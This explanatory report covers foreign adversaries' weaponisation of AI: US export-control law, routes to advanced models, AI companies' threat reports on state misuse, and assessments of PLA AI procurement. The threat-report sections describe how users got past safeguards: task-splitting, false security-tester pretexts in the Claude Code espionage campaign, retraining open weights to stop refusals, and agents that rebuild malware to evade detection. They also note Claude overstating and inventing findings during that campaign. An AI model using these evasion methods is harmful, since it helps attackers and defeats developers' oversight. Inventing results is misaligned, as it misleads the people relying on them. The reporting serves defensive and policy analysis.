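# Weaponisation of AI by foreign adversaries and the US response: threat assessment, export controls and testing before release

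## What weaponisation by a foreign adversary means

Weaponisation of AI by a foreign adversary means that a hostile state or group uses an AI system for military, intelligence, cyber or similar attack purposes. Governments have long restricted exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools and computer chips. These restrictions fit modern AI models badly, because the same model can draft a business letter, find a flaw in a bank's software and sort intercepted messages. The United States has responded with export controls on chips and on access to models, measures against copying and theft, and government testing of new models before release.

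The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a US Senate bill sponsored by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of the largest AI systems to take part in federal testing. Testers would look for several kinds of "adverse AI incident", including "a risk of weaponization by a foreign adversary", a foreign terrorist organisation or another adversary of the US government. The bill defines scheming and gives a seven-part definition of loss of control, but it does not define weaponisation.

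That gap is awkward because the bill counts the risk alone as an incident, even if no foreign state has acted. A tester who read "weaponisation" broadly could find such a risk in nearly every capable model, since a hostile army can use a good translator, while one who took it to mean building weapons would leave out most of what intelligence services do with computers.

"Foreign adversary", by contrast, has a set definition, which the senators borrowed from Commerce Department rules on technology supply chains. The eCFR's *Determination of foreign adversaries* (15 CFR 791.4) lists six as of 7 August 2026: China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and "Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro (Maduro Regime)". The Secretary of Commerce decides who belongs on the list, using intelligence assessments and national strategy documents to judge whether there is a long-term pattern,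 or serious instances, of conduct significantly adverse to US national security or the safety of Americans. The Secretary can change the list with immediate effect and without public comment, so if S. 2938 became law, any such change would also alter who counts as a foreign adversary under it.

The Maduro entry is already out of date. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed a rule on American investment abroad that covers the other five countries but leaves out Venezuela, on the ground that Maduro's regime no longer exists, as Infobae reported in *El Tesoro de EEUU retiró a Venezuela de la lista de países* (2026). The proposal does not change the Commerce Department's list, which is separate from the Treasury's.

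### Military and intelligence use in export law

The closest thing in US law to a definition of weaponisation comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department body that administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rules control exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Two sections of the EAR apply depending on how the foreign buyer will use an item or who the buyer is.

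BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* (section 744.21) defines a military end use as incorporating an item into military equipment, or supporting the development, production, operation or repair of such equipment. Military equipment means anything on the eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* or in certain military classes on the Commerce Department's own control list. Military end users are the armed services, the national guard, the national police, most government intelligence bodies, and any person or company whose work supports a military end use.

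The licence requirement in section 744.21 varies by country. An exporter who knows that an item will go to a military end use or user in Russia or Belarus needs a licence for anything the EAR covers. For China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela, the requirement applies only to items on a set list. Several of these countries are not on the foreign adversary list.

Section 744.22 covers fewer users but more goods. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard. The section names Russia's GRU, North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau, the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department and the intelligence arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, among others. A military-intelligence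 end use is work on military equipment that supports such an organisation. An exporter with knowledge of the end use or user needs a licence for every item subject to the EAR, including for exports to China, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of refusal. BIS wrote these controls to carry out the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lists foreign military intelligence services alongside missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

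Both sections also let BIS tell a single company, through what lawyers call an is-informed letter, that it needs a licence for particular exports, without publishing a rule. The Commerce Department cited section 744.22 in such a letter in June 2026, when it ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence end uses the models made possible.

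These definitions have never fitted AI well, because they start from equipment. Suppose a GRU officer asks a chatbot to summarise stolen emails. The task involves nothing on the munitions list, so it hardly qualifies as a military-intelligence end use. Section 744.22 could still apply because the officer works for a named body, assuming that access to a chatbot counts as an export, which lawyers dispute. If a Chinese civilian intelligence agency made the same request, section 744.21 would govern, and a licence would be needed only if the chatbot were on the set list. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (July 2024) proposed a separate category of "intelligence end users", but the text of section 744.21 that BIS posts as current still puts civilian services under the military heading.

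### Four uses

Dividing weaponisation by the state's aim is useful because the evidence and the law differ for each use.

Using AI in weapons and command systems is closest to the everyday sense of "weaponisation". AI can steer a drone after an enemy has jammed its radio link, pick out vehicles in a camera image, or rank possible targets for a commander. Building a model into a drone is a military end use under any definition. Using AI to help design a chemical or biological weapon also belongs in this category, even though the model never becomes part of the weapon.

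Cyber operations are break-ins to computer systems to steal information or disable something. Attackers have to find a flaw in the victim's software, write code that exploits it, and move through the network to their target. A model that writes good code can help at each step. Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found exploitable flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades, according to a law firm's overview on Mondaq. Defenders need the same skill to find flaws before attackers do, so banning it would hinder defenders as well as attackers.

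Intelligence analysis and surveillance cover what a state does with information it already has, such as transcribing calls, translating documents, matching faces or watching the online activity of dissidents. Much of this is ordinary office work, and a request to translate a letter looks the same whoever makes it. The user is often a police force or a civilian ministry, so it matters that section 744.21 counts police and civilian intelligence services as military end users. Infobae reported that the Treasury's investment proposal also covers deals that could benefit state surveillance systems.

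Influence operations are covert attempts by a state to shift opinion in another country. A model can write the posts, invent the people who appear to post them and answer the replies, all fluently in the local language. Export law fits this use worst, because propaganda involves no military equipment and a marketing firm that a foreign government hires to spread it is neither an army nor an intelligence service. It is unclear whether an influence operation would count as weaponisation under S. 2938.

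Real operations mix these uses. A military unit might break into a political party's email, have a model search the stolen messages for embarrassing passages, and publish those passages through invented personas. Anyone counting cases has to decide whether to count this as one instance of weaponisation or three.

### The models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Which models qualify changes as AI improves, so lawmakers have looked for a firmer definition to use in rules. S. 2938 covers any system whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. That threshold is easy to check against a developer's records, but it measures the computation used in training and is a poor guide to what the model can do. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, which would take effect only after Congress passed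 a resolution approving it.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which the White House published on 2 June 2026, takes the opposite approach. It creates the category of "covered frontier model" for models whose cyber abilities pass a threshold that officials set through classified tests. This comes closer to the actual danger, but it covers only one of the four uses and keeps the standard secret.

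A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the model's design can run the model and alter it. The weights of a hosted model stay on the servers of the developer or a cloud company, and customers use the model by sending requests over the internet. If a model is open-weight, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

Developers keep more control over a model they host than over one whose weights can be downloaded. They put safeguards on their models, such as training, filters and account checks, to stop them from helping with harmful tasks. Users try to get round these with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The developer of a hosted model can watch for jailbreaks, repair the safeguards and close accounts. Someone who has downloaded the weights can retrain the model until it stops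 refusing, on a machine the developer can't monitor.

The danger depends on uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with a model than with the other means available. A model that explains a well-known hacking technique gives little uplift to a military unit that teaches the technique to recruits, but more to an amateur. A model's uplift can also fall as other models improve, because attackers can now download some of them for free. Methods for measuring uplift were still unsettled in late November 2026, when the US government was seeking public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

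The "SI" in that title stands for "Super Intelligence". An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, and for now it gives both terms the same legal meaning (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). The change also renamed the Commerce Department's AI testing body, which is housed in the standards institute NIST. In June 2025, NIST announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). NIST's web page for it is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though most writing about its work still uses CAISI. The centre tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical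 risks. It also assesses adversary countries' models, including for hidden backdoors.

### Four routes to an advanced model

A state that wants advanced AI for any of the four uses can use a hosted American model, copy one, steal one, or build or download a non-American model. Each route gives the state something different, and a US measure that works against one route may have no effect on another.

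A foreign state can use a hosted American model with an account and perhaps a false identity. It gets the model's full ability until someone notices, but it never holds the weights, and every request passes through the developer's servers. The developer's safeguards are the first obstacle, and the US government adds two more. BIS can require a licence before foreigners get access, as it did in June 2026. Under Executive Order 14409, developers may also choose to give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

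Two security agencies have large roles in that scheme. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and its director decides which models count as covered. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian government networks and the operators of critical services such as hospitals and utilities. CISA also helps design the review, and its work on defences matters whichever model an attacker has used. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary review has a weakness, since a major developer can decline to take part.

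Copying works through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. The copier sends a hosted model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, have done this to its models, according to Harvard Law Review. Limiting access and checking suspicious accounts can slow the collection of answers, but closing an account after training has begun does not recover what was taken.

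Stealing a model's weights would give a state the complete model, which it could run in private and strip of safeguards. Licence requirements do little to prevent theft, and the American response to this threat is physical and computer security. The Congressional Research Service reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed defence, energy and intelligence officials, working through the NSA's AI Security Center, to help industry protect data centres and advanced AI. NIST has also drafted security guidance for AI data centres. The guidance is voluntary for private companies, but parts of it are likely to be included in government contracts, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*.

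An adversary that builds its own AI model needs chips, money and skilled people, and the US tries to limit the first two. BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the Treasury's investment rules are meant to keep American capital out of sensitive AI projects in adversary countries. But an adversary can also download an existing model, which takes almost no resources. China's leading models are mostly open-weight, and in July 2026 National Law Review put them months behind the American frontier. Chip controls may delay the next Chinese model, but they cannot withdraw one already published, and an Iranian or North Korean unit can download and use it without an account with an American company. The US's remaining options are to have CAISI measure what such models can do and to strengthen the systems they might be used to attack.

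One route can also lead to another. If a Chinese laboratory distils a hosted American model and publishes the resulting model's weights, every other government on the adversary list can obtain some of the American model's abilities, even if it could not have built or copied a model itself.

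## How AI companies detect state users of their models

The developer of a hosted model may notice a foreign spy or propagandist among its users before anyone else. Three American companies regularly publish reports on the users they catch: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Microsoft adds evidence from its tracking of hacking groups.

### From a first flag to a ban

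An investigation often begins with a classifier, a program that scans prompts and answers for signs of forbidden work. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on mutations affecting how well the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. The applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic's staff looked further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

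Companies also use location as a signal. Anthropic does not serve China, Russia or Iran, and it can demand proof of identity from an account that seems to operate there. Outsiders send tips too. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, alerted Anthropic to a network producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI sent the company a lead about fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

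Investigators next look for other accounts that belong to the same people. In one Chinese case, two seemingly separate operations used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Anthropic tied 16 accounts to two Iranian surveillance units, and 29 to one man who was mass-producing fake news in Bangladesh.

Investigators try to identify users by comparing the activity they see with what others know about hacking groups' servers, malware, targets and working habits (tradecraft). One group Anthropic caught had automated most of an espionage operation against Ukrainian officials, European diplomats and drone manufacturers. It had also tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to send guests' traffic to its own servers, a method Microsoft described in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic judged its findings consistent with public reporting that ties the group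 to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Users also explain their work to the model, which gives AI companies evidence that security firms mostly lack. Iranian propagandists hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but they named their institutions and job titles in conversation and had Claude produce documents with official footers. One user in China said they were an information security officer for the state.

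Linking a person to a government is harder, and Anthropic uses the confidence levels of intelligence agencies to describe these links. It had high confidence that the two Iranian surveillance units were associated with paramilitary security bodies. It had only low confidence that a user who was recruiting informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security and not one of its own officers. In a third case, Anthropic traced what it called a sustained espionage operation to Chinese speakers probably living in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. The group scanned foreign governments' networks, but Anthropic found that its hands-on break-ins concentrated on victims inside China. Anthropic named no government body behind the group. Press summaries tend to merge the finding that an operation came from China with the separate finding that it was carried out for the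 Chinese state.

The company then bans the accounts, and where appropriate warns victims and shares what it knows with the authorities and other companies. It may also publish indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses, domain names and file names, which defenders can look for in their own records. A ban doesn't always end the activity. The operator of the virologists' platform regained access within days. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a system that could intercept communications on all three national mobile networks. After Anthropic closed the account, the state intelligence service could still run the system with a local model.

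### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known investigation. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a hacking operation that used Claude Code, its programming tool. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them, then published the report in November. It labelled the hacking group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state.

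The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

The hackers had built a framework around Claude Code that broke each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The hackers also claimed to work for security firms running defensive tests. The deception worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

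A human chose each target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them, and a human reviewed the findings before approving the break-in. In an example Anthropic published, this stage took Claude one to four hours and a person two to ten minutes. Once inside, Claude gathered passwords, tried them on other systems, copied databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value. In a second example, this took Claude two to six hours, and a person then spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to take.

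Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based the figure on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several operations a second, but it did not publish its method of counting. The percentage measures labour, so someone who picks the target and authorises each escalation may supply a tenth of the effort and still make most of the important decisions.

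Claude's mistakes also slowed the hackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group mostly used ordinary open-source programs for testing security and built its own software to connect them to Claude.

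Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published little they could check. The report names no victims and lists no indicators of compromise, so other companies could not search their records for the same attackers. Anthropic also did not explain in the report why it attributed the group to the Chinese state, so readers have to take the attribution on trust. It may have had good reasons to withhold these details, since victims want privacy and a detailed account would show the hackers how they were caught.

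Later evidence has made the method of attack more plausible, but it does not help establish who GTG-1002 was. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that hackers of every type it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, were now using the same method, and this time it published indicators for many of the cases. Google reported in November that attackers were using or testing several frameworks that coordinate AI agents to scan targets, find weaknesses and attack them, according to the Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

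### What the four states use models for

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers 31 groups or campaigns in cyber operations, influence, surveillance and conventional weapons. The table sorts them by the users' apparent origin, and its last row includes criminals, other governments and private firms. Users' origin does not prove that a government controls them. For example, one of the Russian weapons cases involved a team that Anthropic judged to be freelancers.

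| Apparent origin | Cyber | Influence | Surveillance | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Russia | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Iran | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| North Korea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

These figures cannot show how often each state uses AI, because Anthropic picked its most notable and novel cases, which it says "aren't typical misuse". Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had used AI to write malware and 6.5% to move through networks they had already entered, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. But those percentages cover everyone Anthropic banned under its cyber rules, not only state users. OpenAI has disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since 2024, according to Tom's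 Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*, but that total doesn't indicate how many it missed.

Apart from the AI companies that query Claude in bulk to copy its abilities, most of the Chinese users in Anthropic's report worked on surveillance. One unit was compiling files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Taiwanese Christians and Falun Gong followers. A single office now did work that had once occupied many teams of analysts, producing thousands of investigations a month. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A researcher with apparent links to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences built software for choosing which air defences to jam or attack first, and changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan partway through the work.

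Chinese hackers also use Google's models. In September 2026 Google reported that one espionage group had used language models to research targets and fix problems during break-ins, and another had tried to use Gemini to build an automated system for the early stages of an intrusion, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026).

Russian users concentrated on Ukraine and propaganda. The group that Anthropic connected with Midnight Blizzard targeted more than 20 organisations and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. Staff and contractors of Russian state media used Claude to edit and produce articles and broadcast captions for audiences in Moldova, Latin America and Africa. The freelancers mentioned above were writing software for a swarm of attack drones that could pick targets, including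 people, and detonate without a human decision. They had loaded some of the code onto circuit boards.

OpenAI's most serious Russian case was a fake research centre in Latin America, which aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* reported that OpenAI placed it in the fifth of six categories on a scale of how far an influence operation spreads, its highest rating so far, because politicians in several countries had probably commented on its material. AI did not write most of what the centre published. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that much of it appeared to be original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians.

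Iran's users worked both to control Iranians and to influence foreigners. One surveillance unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year, and a related unit used Claude to build a browser extension that was disguised as a prayer-times tool and collected social media identities. Another user compiled handbooks for targeting US naval forces from public photographs, ship transponders and satellite imagery. Google found a hacking group with probable ties to the Revolutionary Guard using models to gather intelligence, write deceptive emails and develop attack tools, according to ynet's Hebrew report *גוגל*. OpenAI traced seven invented journalists to Iran after real news outlets had published nearly 100 articles under their names.

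North Korea's absence from the table probably reflects Anthropic's choice of cases more than North Korea's use of AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) had already described a North Korean scheme that used Claude to obtain jobs by fraud. In November 2026 Google reported that suspected North Korean hackers targeting cryptocurrency platforms had altered Claude Code's settings on victims' computers so that starting the program installed a backdoor. This attack was aimed at people who use AI, so a developer watching for misuse of its own model could easily miss it.

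### New abilities or more speed

Investigators mostly describe gains in speed and scale. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, said that attackers were mostly still exploiting known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and at greater scale. OpenAI has repeatedly found propagandists adding its models to their existing routines. None of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report depended on an entirely new technique.

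Speed alone can still give attackers an advantage over defenders. Hackers used to lose time whenever a security product began detecting their malware, because they had to rewrite it. The group tied to Midnight Blizzard gave that job to AI agents, which watched for detections and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. If that works reliably, this standard defence no longer slows attackers much.

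The distinction also depends on whose abilities are in question. Intelligence services could already recruit informants in Syrian Arabic, but the Chinese user who did it with Claude knew no Arabic. The model drafted the approaches in dialect, translated the replies as they came in and checked the deception for mistakes. One consultant built most of Mali's interception platform. In northern Yemen, a group used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance code for a rocket, which it then test-fired. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Each of these tasks was already possible for some state, but perhaps not for these people.

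Anthropic tries to judge uplift by speed, scale and depth, but it has no comparison group because it cannot watch the same people attempt the same job without Claude. When it says an operation would otherwise have needed a whole team, it is making an informed guess about staffing. That guess does not address whether a rival model would have worked as well.

Apart from one case of copying, all the misuse that Anthropic reported in September involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the newer Fable or Mythos. The older models were evidently good enough for surveillance. For other tasks, safeguards may have kept users away from the strongest models. One researcher who was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals used only Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the others blocked such work. Anthropic judged that the models gave little more than clerical help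 with data analysis and study design.

### How far to trust the reports

Each company sees only part of an operation. Anthropic can watch a propagandist plan a campaign and write the posts, but has to rely on public sources to learn what happened after publication. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that a Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model, so no single developer had the whole record.

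Google can also find traces of attacks that used models other than its own. Its reports draw on both misuse of Gemini and investigations by Mandiant, its incident response business, whose staff examine victims' systems, according to the May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reported that a Chinese-linked group that broke into US medical facilities had run a model on hijacked cloud systems, where no AI company would have seen the prompts.

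A more serious weakness is that outsiders can't examine the chat logs and account records behind most attributions, though these may be excellent evidence. Some cases have independent support. Journalists at the network Forbidden Stories described one surveillance company's product in 2023, and Anthropic later found someone using Claude to build a very similar one. But such a match usually confirms a method or a product without establishing who the customer is.

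AI is also weakening some of the clues that investigators rely on. Anthropic says that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it, since a lone activist can now run an operation that once suggested a state. Hackers who use stolen account keys are also harder to identify, because their requests appear to come from the keys' owner.

Investigators also need to check users' own statements. The Russians behind the fake research centre asked ChatGPT to find incidents in Latin America for which they could claim credit, even if they had played no part. The Russian drone developers claimed to have government funding, which Anthropic could not verify. People exaggerate their importance to impress whoever pays them, and an investigator who reads their internal reports may repeat the exaggeration.

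The companies also have commercial reasons to publish. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents its findings alongside a Gemini-based security product. Anthropic used its account of the 2025 campaign to argue that defenders need Claude. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two probable Chinese campaigns, one of which consisted of complaints that AI data centres were raising household electricity prices. OpenAI needs those data centres, so it benefits if people associate the complaint with Beijing. But OpenAI did call the debate legitimate, and its finding may well be correct.

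These interests are more likely to affect which cases a company publishes, and how dramatically it describes them, than to make it invent cases. The reports also contain admissions that are embarrassing to the companies. Anthropic, for example, acknowledged that in one Chinese surveillance case Claude had complied across many sessions without any safeguard intervening.

These reports cover only users who were caught, and that is the hardest problem to correct. Users evade safeguards by hiding their location, working through other people's accounts, inventing an innocent purpose or splitting a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, but was less consistent when the same user broke the work up. The propagandists who typed their employer's name into the chat were easy to attribute. An intelligence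 officer who never mentioned an employer and asked only for small pieces of ordinary code might not appear in any report, and skilled hackers can avoid American companies altogether. The published cases therefore give a minimum for state use of these models, and probably overrepresent careless users.

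## How foreign militaries' use of AI is assessed from outside

AI companies cannot see what a Chinese or Russian military unit does with a model it runs on its own machines, so intelligence agencies and independent researchers have to find other evidence. Much of their published work is about China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

### From ambition to regular use

A military's interest in AI can range from a general's speech to a system that soldiers use every day. Analysts can sort what they find into five stages: stated ambition, research, purchase, trial and regular use in the field. Most kinds of source can show progress through only some of these stages, so it matters which kind a claim is based on.

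Speeches and doctrine are evidence of a military's ambitions. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) notes that Xi Jinping has urged the PLA to speed up "intelligentization", its word for building AI and other new technology into warfare. Such statements help outsiders guess where money will go, but militaries announce many plans they never carry out.

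Military journals and patents are evidence of research. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, found PLA patent applications for using language models to summarise foreign websites, process satellite images and turn news reports into databases of events. A patent application describes a design that its inventors may never have built. One military university put OpenAI's logo in its diagrams, but Haver could not tell whether the university had used any OpenAI tool. Journals are valuable partly because their authors admit doubts. In 2024, for example, researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science warned that the limits of ChatGPT-like tools in command systems could have catastrophic consequences.

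Procurement notices are evidence of what a military buys. A tender describes what a unit wants and invites bids, and an award notice names the winner and often the price. Company records can also show who supplied what. TRS, a Chinese data company, indicated in its 2024 annual report that "multiple defense departments" and two PLA universities were customers for its intelligence model. Haver warns that sellers have reason to exaggerate how well such products work.

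Trials and regular use are much harder to observe. Captured equipment can establish whether an army has fielded a component, but only if there is a war and someone recovers the wreckage. Otherwise the best evidence is usually classified: intercepted messages, reports from agents and images from spy satellites.

An army unit may also use an AI model regularly without ever publishing a tender, because officers can download open-weight models for free.

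### Likelihood and confidence

When judgements rest on classified evidence, the public mostly sees only the judgements, so their wording is important. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American analysts, assigns a probability range to each expression of likelihood.

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
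| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts state their confidence in a judgement separately from its likelihood, as high, moderate or low. Confidence depends on how good their sources are, whether the sources agree, and how much of the argument rests on assumptions. Analysts might think it very likely that a unit has tested an AI targeting system but have low confidence in that judgement because all the evidence came from one informant. The directive tells them not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

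US intelligence agencies publish an Annual Threat Assessment for Congress. In the 2025 edition, Dawn reported, they judged that China "almost certainly" had a strategy to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030. They judged it only "likely" that the People's Liberation Army planned to use language models for purposes such as creating fake news. Under the intelligence community's directive on analytic standards, "likely" means a 55 to 80% chance.

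The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) published the next assessment in March 2026. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the agencies called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", noted its use in combat and named China as the most capable competitor to the United States. This time they left out AI-driven disinformation. The omission does not show whether the agencies had changed their view of the threat or only their priorities. A commentator in The National Interest (2026) praised the treatment of technology but complained that the agencies hedged on specific cyber operations that adversaries were already running.

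The Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) on China's forces says that Chinese companies and universities narrowed the performance gap with leading American language models during 2024. It adds that such models are useful for a range of military applications (DefenseScoop, 2025). These judgements concern civilian progress and military potential, so more specific evidence is needed to establish what PLA units actually do with language models.

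### What the PLA buys and asks for

The largest open-source studies of PLA purchasing come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In a 2025 study, McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related work that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, used language models to extract the winners and prices, and checked some of the results by hand.

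The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, and the researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won at least two. Eleven of the top fifteen were state-owned companies or research institutes with long-standing military ties. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that did not report being state-owned, and two-thirds of these were founded after 2010. The researchers think many of the nontraditional vendors have informal or hidden ties to the state.

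Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. The total is not a reliable measure of the PLA's AI budget, because it leaves out secret contracts and 767 notices without a price. It also includes data labelling and hardware that might later run AI software, which many people would not call AI.

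Purchasing seemed to be growing. The PLA published 1,039 of these notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The study reports this as a 16% increase, but its figures give 20%.

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied requests rather than awards. They gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, translated them with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, then read a large subset themselves and checked the relevant ones against the original Chinese. They focused on command, intelligence, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting.

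Some of the requests were very specific. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted a library of faked video, audio and text in at least ten languages, with tools for replacing faces in existing footage. Many of the requests were about finding submarines, where the United States has an advantage that the PLA would like to reduce.

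Probasco and colleagues concluded that the PLA was experimenting very broadly with AI. They did not claim that it had adopted the systems it had requested, because they could not tell from a request whether anyone had produced a workable solution. The small budgets and deadlines of three to six months also suggest that the PLA was seeking prototypes, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

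The researchers' reading of individual requests is uncertain in places. The Chinese word for "target" can refer to any object that a camera detects, and an "algorithm" for tracking satellites may be ordinary orbital mechanics. They included doubtful requests. They did not count requests by purpose because many were too vague or covered several tasks. Phrases such as "many requests" therefore rest on their judgement.

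The sample is also biased, because the PLA posts public notices partly to attract companies that have never worked for it. This probably makes commercial experiments look more important, and secret weapons programmes less important, than they are in the PLA's overall spending. Other researchers would struggle to check the work, because the requests are no longer online and CSET withheld references to individual documents.

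### One tender from Anhui

One case illustrates the limits of this evidence. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a tender that a military unit in Anhui Province published in March 2025 for a "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System". This is a cyber range, a simulated network on which people practise attacking and defending computers. The unit required it to work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and to offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

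The tender is good evidence of what the unit wanted. Within about two months of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, someone there had decided that AI should carry out attacks on the range and had named DeepSeek in the requirements. This goes further than a journal article about what AI might do, because the unit was inviting companies to build the system.

The tender does not establish that any company won the contract, delivered the range or got it to work. Even a working range would not mean that PLA hackers use DeepSeek against real targets, because defenders also need simulated attacks to train against. The words "and other large models" suggest the unit could have managed without DeepSeek. Since DeepSeek publishes its weights, a contractor could have built the whole system without DeepSeek's knowledge.

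To learn more, an analyst would look for an award notice, then for a follow-up order or an article by the unit's officers about training on the range. Proof of use against real targets would have to come from the victims' networks or from classified collection.

McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA is "exploring" the use of Chinese models in cyber operations, which is a fair description. A few paragraphs later they write that it "is deploying those models for military use cases", and use this to argue for keeping restrictions on chips. The procurement requests they describe do not show deployment, and they concede that procurement documents do not support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

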